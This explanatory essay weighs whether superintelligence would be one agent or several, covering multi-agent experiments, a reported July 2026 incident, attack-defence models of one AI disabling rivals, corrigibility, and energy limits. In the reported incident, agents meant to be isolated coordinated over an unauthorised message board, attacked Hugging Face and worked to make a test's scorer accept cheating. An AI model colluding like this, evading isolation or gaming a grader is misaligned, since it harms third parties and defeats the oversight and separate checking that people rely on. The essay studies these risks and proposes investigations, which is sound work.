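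These experiments are limited evidence even about current systems. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of the software and command-line sets. Their statistical model explained a little over a third of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of the tasks set aside for testing. An equal limit on steps also doesn't guarantee equal token use.

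Researchers gave every member of a team the same task, so the results are better evidence about how a superintelligence might organise its work than about whether its parts would share goals. The agents communicated mostly in text, and parts of a superintelligence that could exchange internal data might lose much less information. Comparisons at equal compute also leave out time. A company might pay for ten times as much computation if a thousand agents could finish in a day what would take one agent a year. If the pattern that Kim and colleagues found persists, a superintelligence would have reason to divide broad searches among many instances and leave plans whose steps depend closely on one another to a single instance. A central agent could still be in charge of everything.

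### What do agents do when nobody organises them?

Over two million AI agents have joined MoltBook, a social network where they post and comment without people scripting their conversations. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether a group this large would become more intelligent than its members. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, posted three kinds of problem and left the others to respond.

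The hardest posts were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, and 98.4% of them received no comments. The discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly on its own and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Lack of interest explains most of the gap. On the 35 questions that did receive comments, the discussions got 8.6% right, while GPT-5.2 alone got 14.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 20.0%. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting question.

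An easier problem tested whether agents would combine facts from different users. For example, a post might ask how many points a basketball player scored over four years, while separate comments said that she played 40 games a year and averaged 21 points a game. An agent that read them all only had to calculate 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. Other agents ignored 93 of the 103 posts. Those that took part could usually do the task, since 12 of the 17 comments on the other 10 posts attempted an answer and 11 of those 12 were correct.

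The third problem required almost no reasoning. A post gave a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos, and the next agent had only to continue the sequence. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no replies, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the others continued the sequence correctly. Li and colleagues also examined ordinary posts, in case their own had been unusually uninteresting, and found that even popular discussions rarely went beyond a single round of replies.

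MoltBook is good evidence that capable agents don't automatically become a capable group when they are put in contact, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't become one. The agents had no common project and lost nothing by ignoring a stranger's maths problem. Two million people on a social network might have ignored it too.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The company was running a difficult test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents from several models. Redwood and METR (2026), which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Of these agents, 688 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company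 that hosts AI models and data, according to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents used the board. The rest may never have found it, so this doesn't show that they would have declined to cooperate. More than half of the agents that did use it joined the attack, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum discussion of the findings, describes one that refused after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious.

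The agents also organised themselves to some extent. The Standard reports that one issued hundreds of instructions to the others, although nobody had made it their leader. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that created the board was running low on computation, it passed its work to a new agent with more available. The successor then assigned jobs to the rest. Shulman expected members of a superorganism to make way for successors like this. But an agent about to run out of computation gives up very little by handing over its work, so the episode doesn't show that it would sacrifice itself for the group.

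OpenAI's initial account, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, suggested that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR's later investigation inferred a somewhat different motive, which noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises as learning how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents spent several days working together to make that program accept cheating. On this account, the agents attacked a company to get a better test result, which didn't require a larger shared ambition.

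The evidence about motive is less certain than the evidence about scale. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI requested the outside investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators had six days at the company. Redwood says OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted.

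The contrast with MoltBook suggests that a common task does more than group size to make agents act together. Every agent in ExploitGym faced a similar problem, so a discovery by one could help the others. But the two groups also had different models, instructions and tools, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. For superintelligence, the July incident mainly shows that assigning agents to separate workspaces may not keep them separate. Because it lasted only days and involved one company's agents on one kind of test, it can't show whether such a group would keep acting together once its members had different jobs.

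### How could researchers identify a shared goal?

Agents can cooperate because they have the same task, because training gave them the same habits, or because they share a goal that goes beyond the task. The July incident is consistent with all three. The agents were all trying to do well on the same test, and The Standard reports that they had a strong tendency to help one another. Developers train models to be helpful, so one agent might help another simply in response to a request.

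Cooperation based on a task should end when the task does, and an operator could prevent it by giving agents different jobs. A shared goal could persist through both changes. Researchers could test for a shared goal by changing the agents' tasks and models separately and seeing which agents still cooperate.

| Experiment | A shared task explains the cooperation | A habit of helping explains it | A shared goal explains it |
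|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of one model get opposing tasks** | They compete | They help whoever asks, even an opponent | They favour the same outcome, even if some of them fail at their tasks |
| **One copy requests help with something that would harm the suspected goal** | Others help only if it benefits their own task | Others help | Others refuse or obstruct it |
| **Different models get the same task** | They cooperate | They cooperate if their training gave them similar habits | They cooperate only while the task serves each model's goal |

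The tests would have to allow for coincidence, because two copies may take the same action after reasoning separately. Researchers could check by giving one copy a new fact and seeing whether the others change their plans only after that copy has had a chance to tell them. Agreement between models from different developers is also hard to interpret, since Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data makes the models' preferences similar.

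METR has called for investigations of this kind. As The Decoder describes the proposal, companies would record incidents systematically, and independent researchers would ideally examine the most serious ones to find out what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. Researchers could start with the July records, because OpenAI ran several models on the same test. Among the agents that found the message board, they could compare how often each model's agents joined the attack. A large difference would suggest that training influenced the decision to join, though researchers would first have to check that the agents had received the same instructions and seen the same messages.

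## Would there be one superintelligence or several, and which is safer for people?

If rival developers trained different models, there would be several superintelligent agents even if all the copies of each model acted together. Those agents could merge into one, or one could disable the rest. Disabling the rest would require a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete control of the world.

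### What counts as a decisive lead?

Takahashi defines Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" more exactly. An agent has one if it has an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. A state with the strongest army in the world doesn't have one if a weaker state can still destroy its capital with a missile. An AI could have a decisive advantage over every human government but not over a second AI that is nearly as capable.

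An agent can also have a large lead and not use it to take over. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The early American arsenal was small, so the lead may not have been decisive, and American leaders may have been unwilling to start another war. A superintelligence might be able to keep its lead without a war. Bostrom suggests an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to keep others from catching up, especially in the fields that mattered most for its security.

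### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, ask when the first powerful AI could disable the second before the second had protected itself. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model compares three lengths of time:

1. Lag time is how far the second AI's development starts behind the first's.
2. Attack time is how long a fully developed AI takes to plan and carry out an attack.
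3. Defence time is how long a fully developed AI takes to plan and set up a defence.

An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence and fails against one that has. The first AI therefore wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the second AI starts building a defence 15 days after the first is ready to act, and the defence takes 10 days. The second AI will be safe 25 days after the first is ready, so a 20-day attack would succeed, but a 30-day attack would come too late. The 20-day attack succeeds because the second AI starts so late, even though it can build a defence in half the time the attack takes.

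Both AIs also need time to develop, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume they need the same amount, so development time doesn't affect the outcome. If development takes 40 days, the 20-day attack arrives on day 60 and the defence is ready on day 65. If it takes 400 days, these happen on days 420 and 425. In this model, a sudden rise to high intelligence is no more likely than a gradual one to leave a single survivor, unless it also changes one of the other three times.

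Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack and the defence would be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities instead. The three times can fall in six orders. If the lag alone or the defence alone is longer than the attack, the first AI is certain to win. If the attack is the longest of the three, the outcome depends on whether it is also longer than the other two combined.

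| Order, from longest to shortest | Does the first AI win? | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Lag, attack, defence** | Yes | 0.70 |
| **Lag, defence, attack** | Yes | 0.20 |
| **Defence, attack, lag** | Yes | 0.01 |
| **Defence, lag, attack** | Yes | 0.01 |
| **Attack, lag, defence** | Perhaps | 0.04 |
| **Attack, defence, lag** | Perhaps | 0.04 |

The probabilities of the four cases where the first AI is certain to win add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on its chance of winning, because it could also win in some of the remaining cases. The 20-day attack above is one of these remaining cases, because it takes longer than either the lag or the defence alone, but no longer than the two combined.

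The figure of 0.92 is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the probabilities of an imaginary person who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. Of the 0.92, 0.91 comes from cases in which the lag is longer than the attack, so the result follows mostly from assuming that AIs will be months apart and able to attack within days.

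Different assumptions can reverse the result. In another of their examples, each of the three times follows a bell curve. The lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, which gives the first AI about a 0.3% chance of winning. If the lag averaged 30 days, with everything else the same, its chance would be about 75%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, provisionally, that defending may take longer than attacking. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have time to find one. The attack fails only if both find the same flaw, which has a 1% chance. A defender with the resources to find and repair all 100 would be safe. Cyberattacks may therefore be easier than defence when both sides invest little, but harder when both invest a lot. It isn't obvious which case would apply to two superintelligences that could each search for flaws day and night.

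### Which assumptions drive the result?

The basic model rests on eight assumptions:

1. The first AI can attack but not defend, and the second can defend but not attack.
2. Each AI acts as soon as it can.
3. Each knows which of them is first.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always works against a rival without a defence and never works against one that has it.
6. The AIs confront each other only once.
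7. Neither knows what the other has decided to do.
8. They can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four. An AI that weighs up its options, for example, will attack only if the possible gain justifies the risk. If p is its chance of victory, and V, F and N are the values it places on victory, a failed attack and no attack, it should attack if

pV + (1 − p)F > N

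Suppose an AI values defeating a rival at 100, leaving it alone at 60, and a failed attack at 0. The AI should attack only if its chance of victory is above 60%. If a failed attack would do it little harm and is worth 50, the chance only needs to be above 20%. If failure is no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of victory is worth taking. The AI would have more to lose if the rival could retaliate or stop trading with it.

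It matters much less whether each AI can choose between attack and defence. An attack by the second AI would succeed only if the lag and the attack together took less time than the first AI's defence. With a 15-day lag and a 20-day attack, the first AI would have 35 days to prepare. The second would also risk being disabled while still planning.

Uncertainty about who is ahead encourages defence, because an AI that may be second has less chance of a successful attack and more reason to fear one. Additional rivals have a similar effect, because an AI must defeat all of them to rule alone and may have to divide its resources among them. If it had an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals, it would have only a 33% chance of defeating all five. The chances might not be independent, though. If all five used the same software, a single flaw in it could let the AI defeat them all.

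The assumption about bargaining is harder to accept. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's two explanations for war, hidden information and promises that neither side can enforce. If the second AI handed over some of its resources to avoid an attack, the first would become stronger and could attack anyway. They add that if bargains did hold, perhaps because the AIs gained a lot from trade, several AIs would be more likely to survive. But a merger is also a bargain, and it would leave only one agent. The model can therefore show when one AI would defeat the others, but even if that is unlikely, the AIs might still merge into one in the long run.

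### How far apart are the leading developers?

Tests of current AI models give a rough idea of the lag. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no later model has led for as long. Seventeen other models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

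The lag between rival developers can be longer than that, because a developer often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. If it counted only clear differences, several leads would be somewhat longer.

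Scores offer another way to estimate the lag. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so two points represent about seven weeks of progress. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, a skill that would probably matter a great deal in a cyberattack.

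Developers further back trail the leaders by months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. On tests of hacking ability, they trail by six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

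| Who is behind | Who is ahead | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, September 2026** | OpenAI | 7 weeks, converted from scores |
| **Open-weight models, in general** | Closed models | 4 months |
| **Open-weight models, in hacking** | Closed models | 6–7 months |
| **Chinese models** | American models | 7 months |

These conversions from scores to time are imprecise. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, which would be about seven months at 14 points a year, not four. The results also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on questions about assembling furniture. Because the index uses release dates, it doesn't measure how long a developer had been using a model privately before releasing it.

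Suppose two superintelligences were about 50 days apart and a defence took 10 days. The first would win if it could attack within 60 days. If they were seven months apart, it would have about 220 days to attack. There are no comparable measurements of how long such attacks and defences would take, so the data on lags can't show on their own whether the first would win. But they are evidence against assuming that one developer will be years ahead.

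The same lag could also matter more in future. If two AIs double their computing power every seven weeks, the one that is seven weeks ahead has twice as much as the other. If they double it every week, the leader has 128 times as much.

### Would a small lead be enough?

Takahashi argues that even a large lead in computing power may give an AI little advantage. He considers agents that control similar amounts of energy and matter, and whose success depends mainly on predicting one another. Many prediction problems become much harder as they grow. For example, if every move has two possible replies, each further move an AI plans ahead doubles the computation it needs. An AI that can plan 40 moves ahead could then plan only 47 with 128 times the computing power.

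A useful prediction must also reach further ahead than the opponent's reaction time and any delay in communication. Otherwise the opponent will respond before the AI can use the prediction. An AI seeking to rule would have to predict the rest of the world too, including accidents. Takahashi concludes that an AI would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival to be sure that none could outsmart it.

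This argument is strongest for problems whose difficulty doubles with each step, but the difficulty of other problems grows more slowly. If the computation needed rises with the square of a problem's size, 128 times the computing power lets an AI handle problems about 11 times as large. Even when difficulty does double with each step, looking seven moves further ahead might be enough. In chess, looking a few moves further than an otherwise equal opponent often wins the game. An attacker also doesn't need to predict everything its rival might do if it has found one flaw the rival missed.

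Takahashi describes two ways a lead could still become decisive. An AI could gain control of most of the world's computing power, or it could keep improving its own hardware so that its lead grew exponentially. He accepts that luck might start the process, since an AI that happened to get extra resources could use them to secure a permanent lead before its rivals caught up. He calls this a "frozen accident" because a temporary difference becomes fixed.

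For similar reasons, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* expects several AIs to share power. It argues that extra intelligence brings a less than proportional benefit, that hardware takes time to build, and that the leading developers are close together. Current data support the last point well. The first two would be less reassuring if a superintelligence could attack using existing computers, since it would not have to wait for factories.

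### Is one safer than several?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with several superintelligences. They imagine that each new one has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and those can defend people's interests. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

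Most people would rather have a guaranteed tenth of all resources, as long as it was enough to live on, than a 10% chance of controlling everything and a 90% chance of losing everything. Someone who cared only about the total resources used for human purposes would be indifferent, because the average amount is the same either way.

A tenth of the AIs can be counted on to be aligned only if each turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others. Copies of one model aren't independent, because they have the same dispositions. Models from different developers may share faults if their training is similar. Suppose there are 20 superintelligences, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned AI is enough to protect people. If developers trained all 20 independently, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the 20 are copies of three independently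 trained models, the chance is about 27%.

War among several AIs could cancel the benefit of having more than one. Suppose people survive only if at least one AI is aligned and the AIs avoid a catastrophic war. A single ruling AI has no rival to fight, so people's chance of survival under it is the 10% chance that it is aligned. The last column of the table below shows how likely a war among several AIs would have to be for people to be safer with one.

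| Origin of the 20 AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | One AI is safer if the risk of catastrophic war is above |
|---|---|---|
| **20 independent models** | 88% | 89% |
| **Three independent models** | 27% | 63% |
| **One model** | 10% | 0% |

If several superintelligences were copies of a single model, people would face the risk of war between them without a better chance that one would advocate for people. The copies might be less likely to fight each other, but then they would be close to a single agent.

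The table may overstate the case for several AIs, because one aligned AI among 20 might be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves refer to a critical mass of aligned AIs. They also mention that safety features might make aligned AIs slightly less capable, which is called an alignment tax. If aligned AIs took longer to develop or to defend themselves, they would be among the first defeated.

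A higher rate of alignment doesn't automatically favour several AIs either. Suppose each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned. A single ruling AI would be safe 90% of the time. With 20 independent AIs, there would almost certainly be many advocates for people, but only a 12% chance that all 20 were aligned. People would be far safer with a single ruler if any one misaligned AI could release a plague that the others couldn't stop, but safer with 20 if the aligned majority could reliably prevent such attacks.

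Much therefore depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a world of several AIs is dangerous and, according to the Lag-Attack-Defense model, less likely to last. If defence is easier, several AIs can coexist, and aligned ones have a better chance of protecting people. So some of the conditions that would keep power divided would also make divided power safe. But even if nobody could win a war, the AIs could still become one agent by merging.

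### The case for one

A singleton could end arms races, which waste resources even if no war follows. Suppose two AIs each have 100 units of resources and spend 40 on weapons. If both spent 10, their relative strength would be the same, and they would have 60 more units between them for other uses. But each would have to trust the other not to build weapons in secret, a problem that a single agent in control of both wouldn't have.

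A singleton could also prevent harm that competition causes without anyone intending it. AIs that pursue only growth may gradually take over if they get more resources than AIs that also spend something on people's welfare. Bostrom argues that a singleton could change the rules so that harmful traits no longer brought success. It could also prevent one state or group from using a technological lead to seize enormous wealth at everyone else's expense.

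People might suffer badly in a conflict between AIs even if none of the AIs wished them harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare these people to civilian casualties, and accept that if such conflict were likely to persist, it could be better to take the one-time gamble on a single ruler, or singleton. That gamble includes the risk that a singleton taking power by force would cause the war it was supposed to prevent, though one formed through a peaceful merger would not. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous.

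A bad singleton, however, would have no rivals or neighbours to correct it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but people would have no way to make it do so.

A merger might preserve more of what people gain from having several AIs than one AI destroying the others would. The merged AI could give some weight to each original AI's goals, whereas a sole survivor would keep only its own. An aligned AI in the merger might therefore secure a share for people, though the weight its goals received would depend on how well it could bargain. People with no aligned AI on their side and no power of their own would have nothing to bargain with.

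### What unity would change for people

People can sometimes gain influence by playing stronger powers off against each other. Suppose two superintelligences each control 45% of the world's military power and people control the other 10%. If the AIs are enemies, people can decide which of them has a majority, so both have reason to offer them something. If the AIs merge, they have 90% between them and don't need people's support. They also wouldn't need it if they were copies of each other that only appeared to be rivals.

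Several AIs could also cooperate against people without becoming one agent, so rivalry among them would help people only if the AIs couldn't find a deal that left people out. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European states that were fierce rivals agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

People might struggle to bargain with AIs even if there were several. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that people and human-level AIs would have trouble judging each other's strength, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. He also expects both sides to struggle to make credible promises. An aligned AI could help by explaining what the others could do, if people had good reason to trust it.

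Unity would also weaken one of the simplest safety measures, having one AI check another's work. Suppose a checker notices 80% of dangerous plans. Two checkers that make independent mistakes would together miss only 4%, but two with the same blind spots would still miss 20%. If both share the goal that a dangerous plan serves, they may approve it every time. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and joined an attack, so people can't assume that a second AI is independent just because it runs in another workspace.

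People could use checkers of different designs, trained on different data by developers who don't share their methods. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a method that aligns one kind of AI may not work on another. Copies of one model are easier to examine, because a fault that researchers find in one copy is probably in all of them. If that model will have sole control, though, researchers have to find every serious fault before it takes over. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* likewise argues that a single ruler would have to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt.

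#### Could people rely on the AIs' laws?

In his essay *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson suggested that people might not need AIs to share their values. He compared the future to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer the locals and mostly needs them to respect property rights. If AIs kept the peace with people through the same laws they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they barely understood. The AIs would protect those laws because they would rely on them in dealing with each other.

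Dai replied in 2019 that AIs might not need such laws, because two AIs that had combined their goals would not need courts or property rights to settle disputes. People's efforts to preserve today's legal institutions would then probably be wasted. Dai also objected that even a comfortable retirement could be a great loss if it left people with no say in what happened to the rest of the universe.

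His reply is weaker if merging is risky or takes a lot of resources, because AIs would then keep using contracts and need some way to enforce them. Even so, Hanson's hope could fail, because AIs that relied on laws could write one set for themselves and another for people, as the states at the Berlin Conference in effect did. Fear of the precedent might stop them. If the strongest AIs took the property of everyone too weak to resist, the weakest remaining AI would have reason to worry that it would be next. A single agent would have no such fear, so people would have to rely on its goals or on limits they had built into it beforehand.

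#### Could an AI that people can correct merge?

Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning they let people shut them down or change how they work. Dai pointed out that corrigibility could prevent AIs from merging. Suppose a corrigible AI and an incorrigible one plan to build a joint successor. If people can alter the successor, the incorrigible AI has no guarantee that its share of the goals will survive. If people can't alter it, the corrigible AI has helped to remove its own overseers' control. Two corrigible AIs that answer to different groups of people face the same difficulty, because neither group would want the other to be able to change the successor.

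Corrigible AIs could then be at a disadvantage. If two incorrigible AIs save 20 units of resources by merging, a corrigible competitor must go without that saving or find it elsewhere. Developers and governments that feared falling behind would have a reason to give up the power to correct their AIs. Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep AIs competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate with other AIs.

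This is a disadvantage only if some AIs are incorrigible. If every powerful AI were corrigible and answered to a different group of people, their inability to merge would help keep power divided, which is what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want. Governments would have to enforce the rule everywhere, since two AIs that escaped it could merge and outcompete the rest. Governments could also allow mergers under joint human control, but the groups would have to agree on who could correct the merged AI, and for what reasons.

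### Preparing for either outcome

People will have to make many decisions before they know whether there will be one superintelligence or several, but some measures would help either way. One is to use current AI to find and fix flaws in important computer systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect this to shorten the time a second AI would need to defend itself. It would also make it harder for any misaligned AI to take control from people.

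They also recommend limits on the resources that AIs can use. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The second AI's defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarce resources make both the attack and the defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the defence is ready after 51 + 75 = 126. Scarcity helps the defender here because it doesn't lengthen the lag. It would also slow AI research and give people more time to prepare. An AI that already controlled most of the world's computers might be able to ignore the limits, so they would have to be in place early.

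Other measures, such as increasing the number of developers, involve a trade-off. With more developers, the gaps between them would probably be smaller, and it would be harder for one AI to defeat the rest. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that it would also be harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable them in time. Someone who thinks such an agreement is possible has good reason to want fewer developers, even though one of them might then get further ahead.

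## How much energy could a superintelligence use?

Whether there is one superintelligence or several, the computers running them would need electricity. This would threaten people's energy supply only if the computers used a large share of the available energy.

### Power and energy

Physicists measure energy in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, and one watt (W) is one joule per second. A kettle that draws 2,000 W for three minutes uses 360,000 joules. Energy statistics often use terawatt-hours (TWh) per year. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and a terawatt-hour is the energy that one terawatt supplies in an hour.

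Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics and advises governments. A year has 8,760 hours, so their average power was about 0.055 TW, or 55 gigawatts (GW). A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in 8.4 million joules every 86,400 seconds, an average of about 97 W.

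The table below takes its figures for world energy use and the Sun's output from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). The figure for sunlight is calculated from two numbers used in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). Sunlight delivers 1,360 W to each square metre that faces the Sun directly. This averages 340 W per square metre over Earth's whole surface of 510 trillion square metres, including the night side.

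| | Average power in watts | In other units | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One human body** | 100 | 0.1 kW | 2,000 kilocalories a day, rounded up |
| **Food for all people** | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.8 TW | 100 W × 8.1 billion people |
| **Data centres, 2025** | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 55 GW | IEA |
| **World energy use** | 2 × 10¹³ | 20 TW | Sharma |
| **Sunlight reaching Earth** | 1.73 × 10¹⁷ | 173,000 TW | Calculated from Balbi and Lingam |
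| **The Sun's total output** | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 380 trillion TW | Sharma |

In 2025, data centres used about 7% as much energy as people got from food, and about 0.3% of the world's total energy use. The 0.3% figure slightly understates their share, because the world total counts all the energy in the fuel that power stations burn, and the stations lose much of it as heat.

### How much would a superintelligence need?

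Sharma estimates how much computation a given energy supply could support by multiplying total power by the fraction used for computing and the number of calculations a computer performs per joule. For AI hardware in everyday use, Sharma assumes a trillion calculations per joule. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, though estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ depending on which events in a neuron count as a calculation. At 10¹⁶ calculations a second, current hardware needs 10,000 W to match a brain, which runs on about 20 W.

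This gives a rough minimum for the power a superintelligence would need. To meet Genewein and colleagues' standard, it might have to do in one year what 50,000 experts would do in ten. That is the work of 500,000 brains at once, which would need 5 GW on current hardware. Because of the uncertainty about the brain, the figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 GW. Even 50 GW is slightly less than data centres already use.

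The estimate assumes that a computer gets as much intelligence out of each calculation as a brain does. Sharma uses the brain only as a benchmark, and today's software might get much less out of each calculation or, on some problems, more. Even so, a shortage of energy probably wouldn't prevent a superintelligence from existing. If all 20 TW of the world's energy went to computing, it would support the equivalent of about two billion brains by Sharma's estimate, or 4,000 systems that just met the threshold for superintelligence. The effect on people's energy supply therefore depends more on how much a superintelligence's energy use would grow than on how much the first one would need.

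### How long would growth take?

If data centres keep doubling their energy use, they will reach any fixed amount in surprisingly few doublings. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting amount. World energy use is about 360 times what data centres used in 2025, so they would reach it after about 8.5 doublings.

The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030. That is growth of 14.4% a year, or a doubling every 5.2 years. The table compares that pace with a doubling every year.

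| Data centres' power reaches | Doublings from 55 GW | Years at the IEA's pace | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food energy for all people** | 3.9 | 20 | 4 |
| **Present world energy use** | 8.5 | 44 | 8.5 |
| **All sunlight reaching Earth** | 21.6 | 111 | 22 |
| **The Sun's total output** | 52.6 | 271 | 53 |

The IEA's pace is a forecast only to 2030, because the IEA bases its model on the servers that manufacturers expect to ship, and the industry projects shipments only about five years ahead. Current shortages also hold the figure down. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least late 2027. It thinks growth after 2030 could be faster as these shortages ease, or slower if AI makes less money than investors hope. Growth is already much faster for AI alone.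 Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Doubling every year is hard to sustain because each doubling requires as much new capacity as all the earlier ones together. To go from 10 TW to 20 TW in a year, the industry would have to add 10,000 GW of working computers and the power stations to run them. The IEA expects it to add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. Balbi and Lingam estimate that the world used about 6,000 TWh of energy a year in 1800, so world energy use has taken more than two centuries to double about five times.

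A superintelligence might build much faster than people by designing better factories and running them with robots, but it could not skip every delay. Takahashi points out that an agent that wants to exploit a new physical effect has to test it, and that a test takes at least as long as the effect does. Simulating unfamiliar physics in enough detail usually takes longer than watching it happen. Yearly doubling is therefore best read as an illustration of very fast growth. There is no evidence yet that anyone could sustain it for decades.

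### The Landauer limit

Better hardware would let a superintelligence do more with each joule. Physics sets a minimum for one part of computing, the erasure of information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states of the cell have become one, so the cell has lost entropy, a measure of the number of states a system could be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the least heat for each erased bit is

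E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, close to room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that erased a billion billion bits every second at this limit would need 3 thousandths of a watt.

A single switch in a modern logic gate uses between a thousand and a million times the Landauer limit, according to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026). The paper also calculates that a language model uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy for each token it writes. That minimum covers only the 12 or so bits in the finished token, but the model performs about a trillion calculations to choose it, so most of the gap would remain even if every switch reached the Landauer limit.

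Takahashi estimates that a calculation on 10-bit numbers destroys between 10 and about 33 bits of information, so the minimum energy it needs is at most about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Current hardware does a trillion calculations per joule, so each one uses 10⁻¹² joules, ten million times as much. A computer operating at that minimum could match the brain's calculations with a thousandth of a watt.

According to the IEA, leading AI chips have delivered 30–40% more computation per joule each year over the past decade. At 35% a year, they would take about 54 years to close a ten-million-fold gap, but the IEA says the gains are slowing as manufacturers find it harder to shrink transistors. Chips also could not quite reach the limit. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer at the limit would have to stay in equilibrium with its surroundings throughout,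 so any calculation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy.

Cooling the chips would not get around this on Earth. At 3 K, the limit for each bit is a hundredth of the limit at 300 K. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to a room at 300 K, which cancels the saving exactly.

### Computing without erasing

A computer that erased nothing could avoid the Landauer limit. Ordinary chips discard information at almost every step. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One simple design returns the first bit unchanged and a second bit that records whether the two inputs differed.

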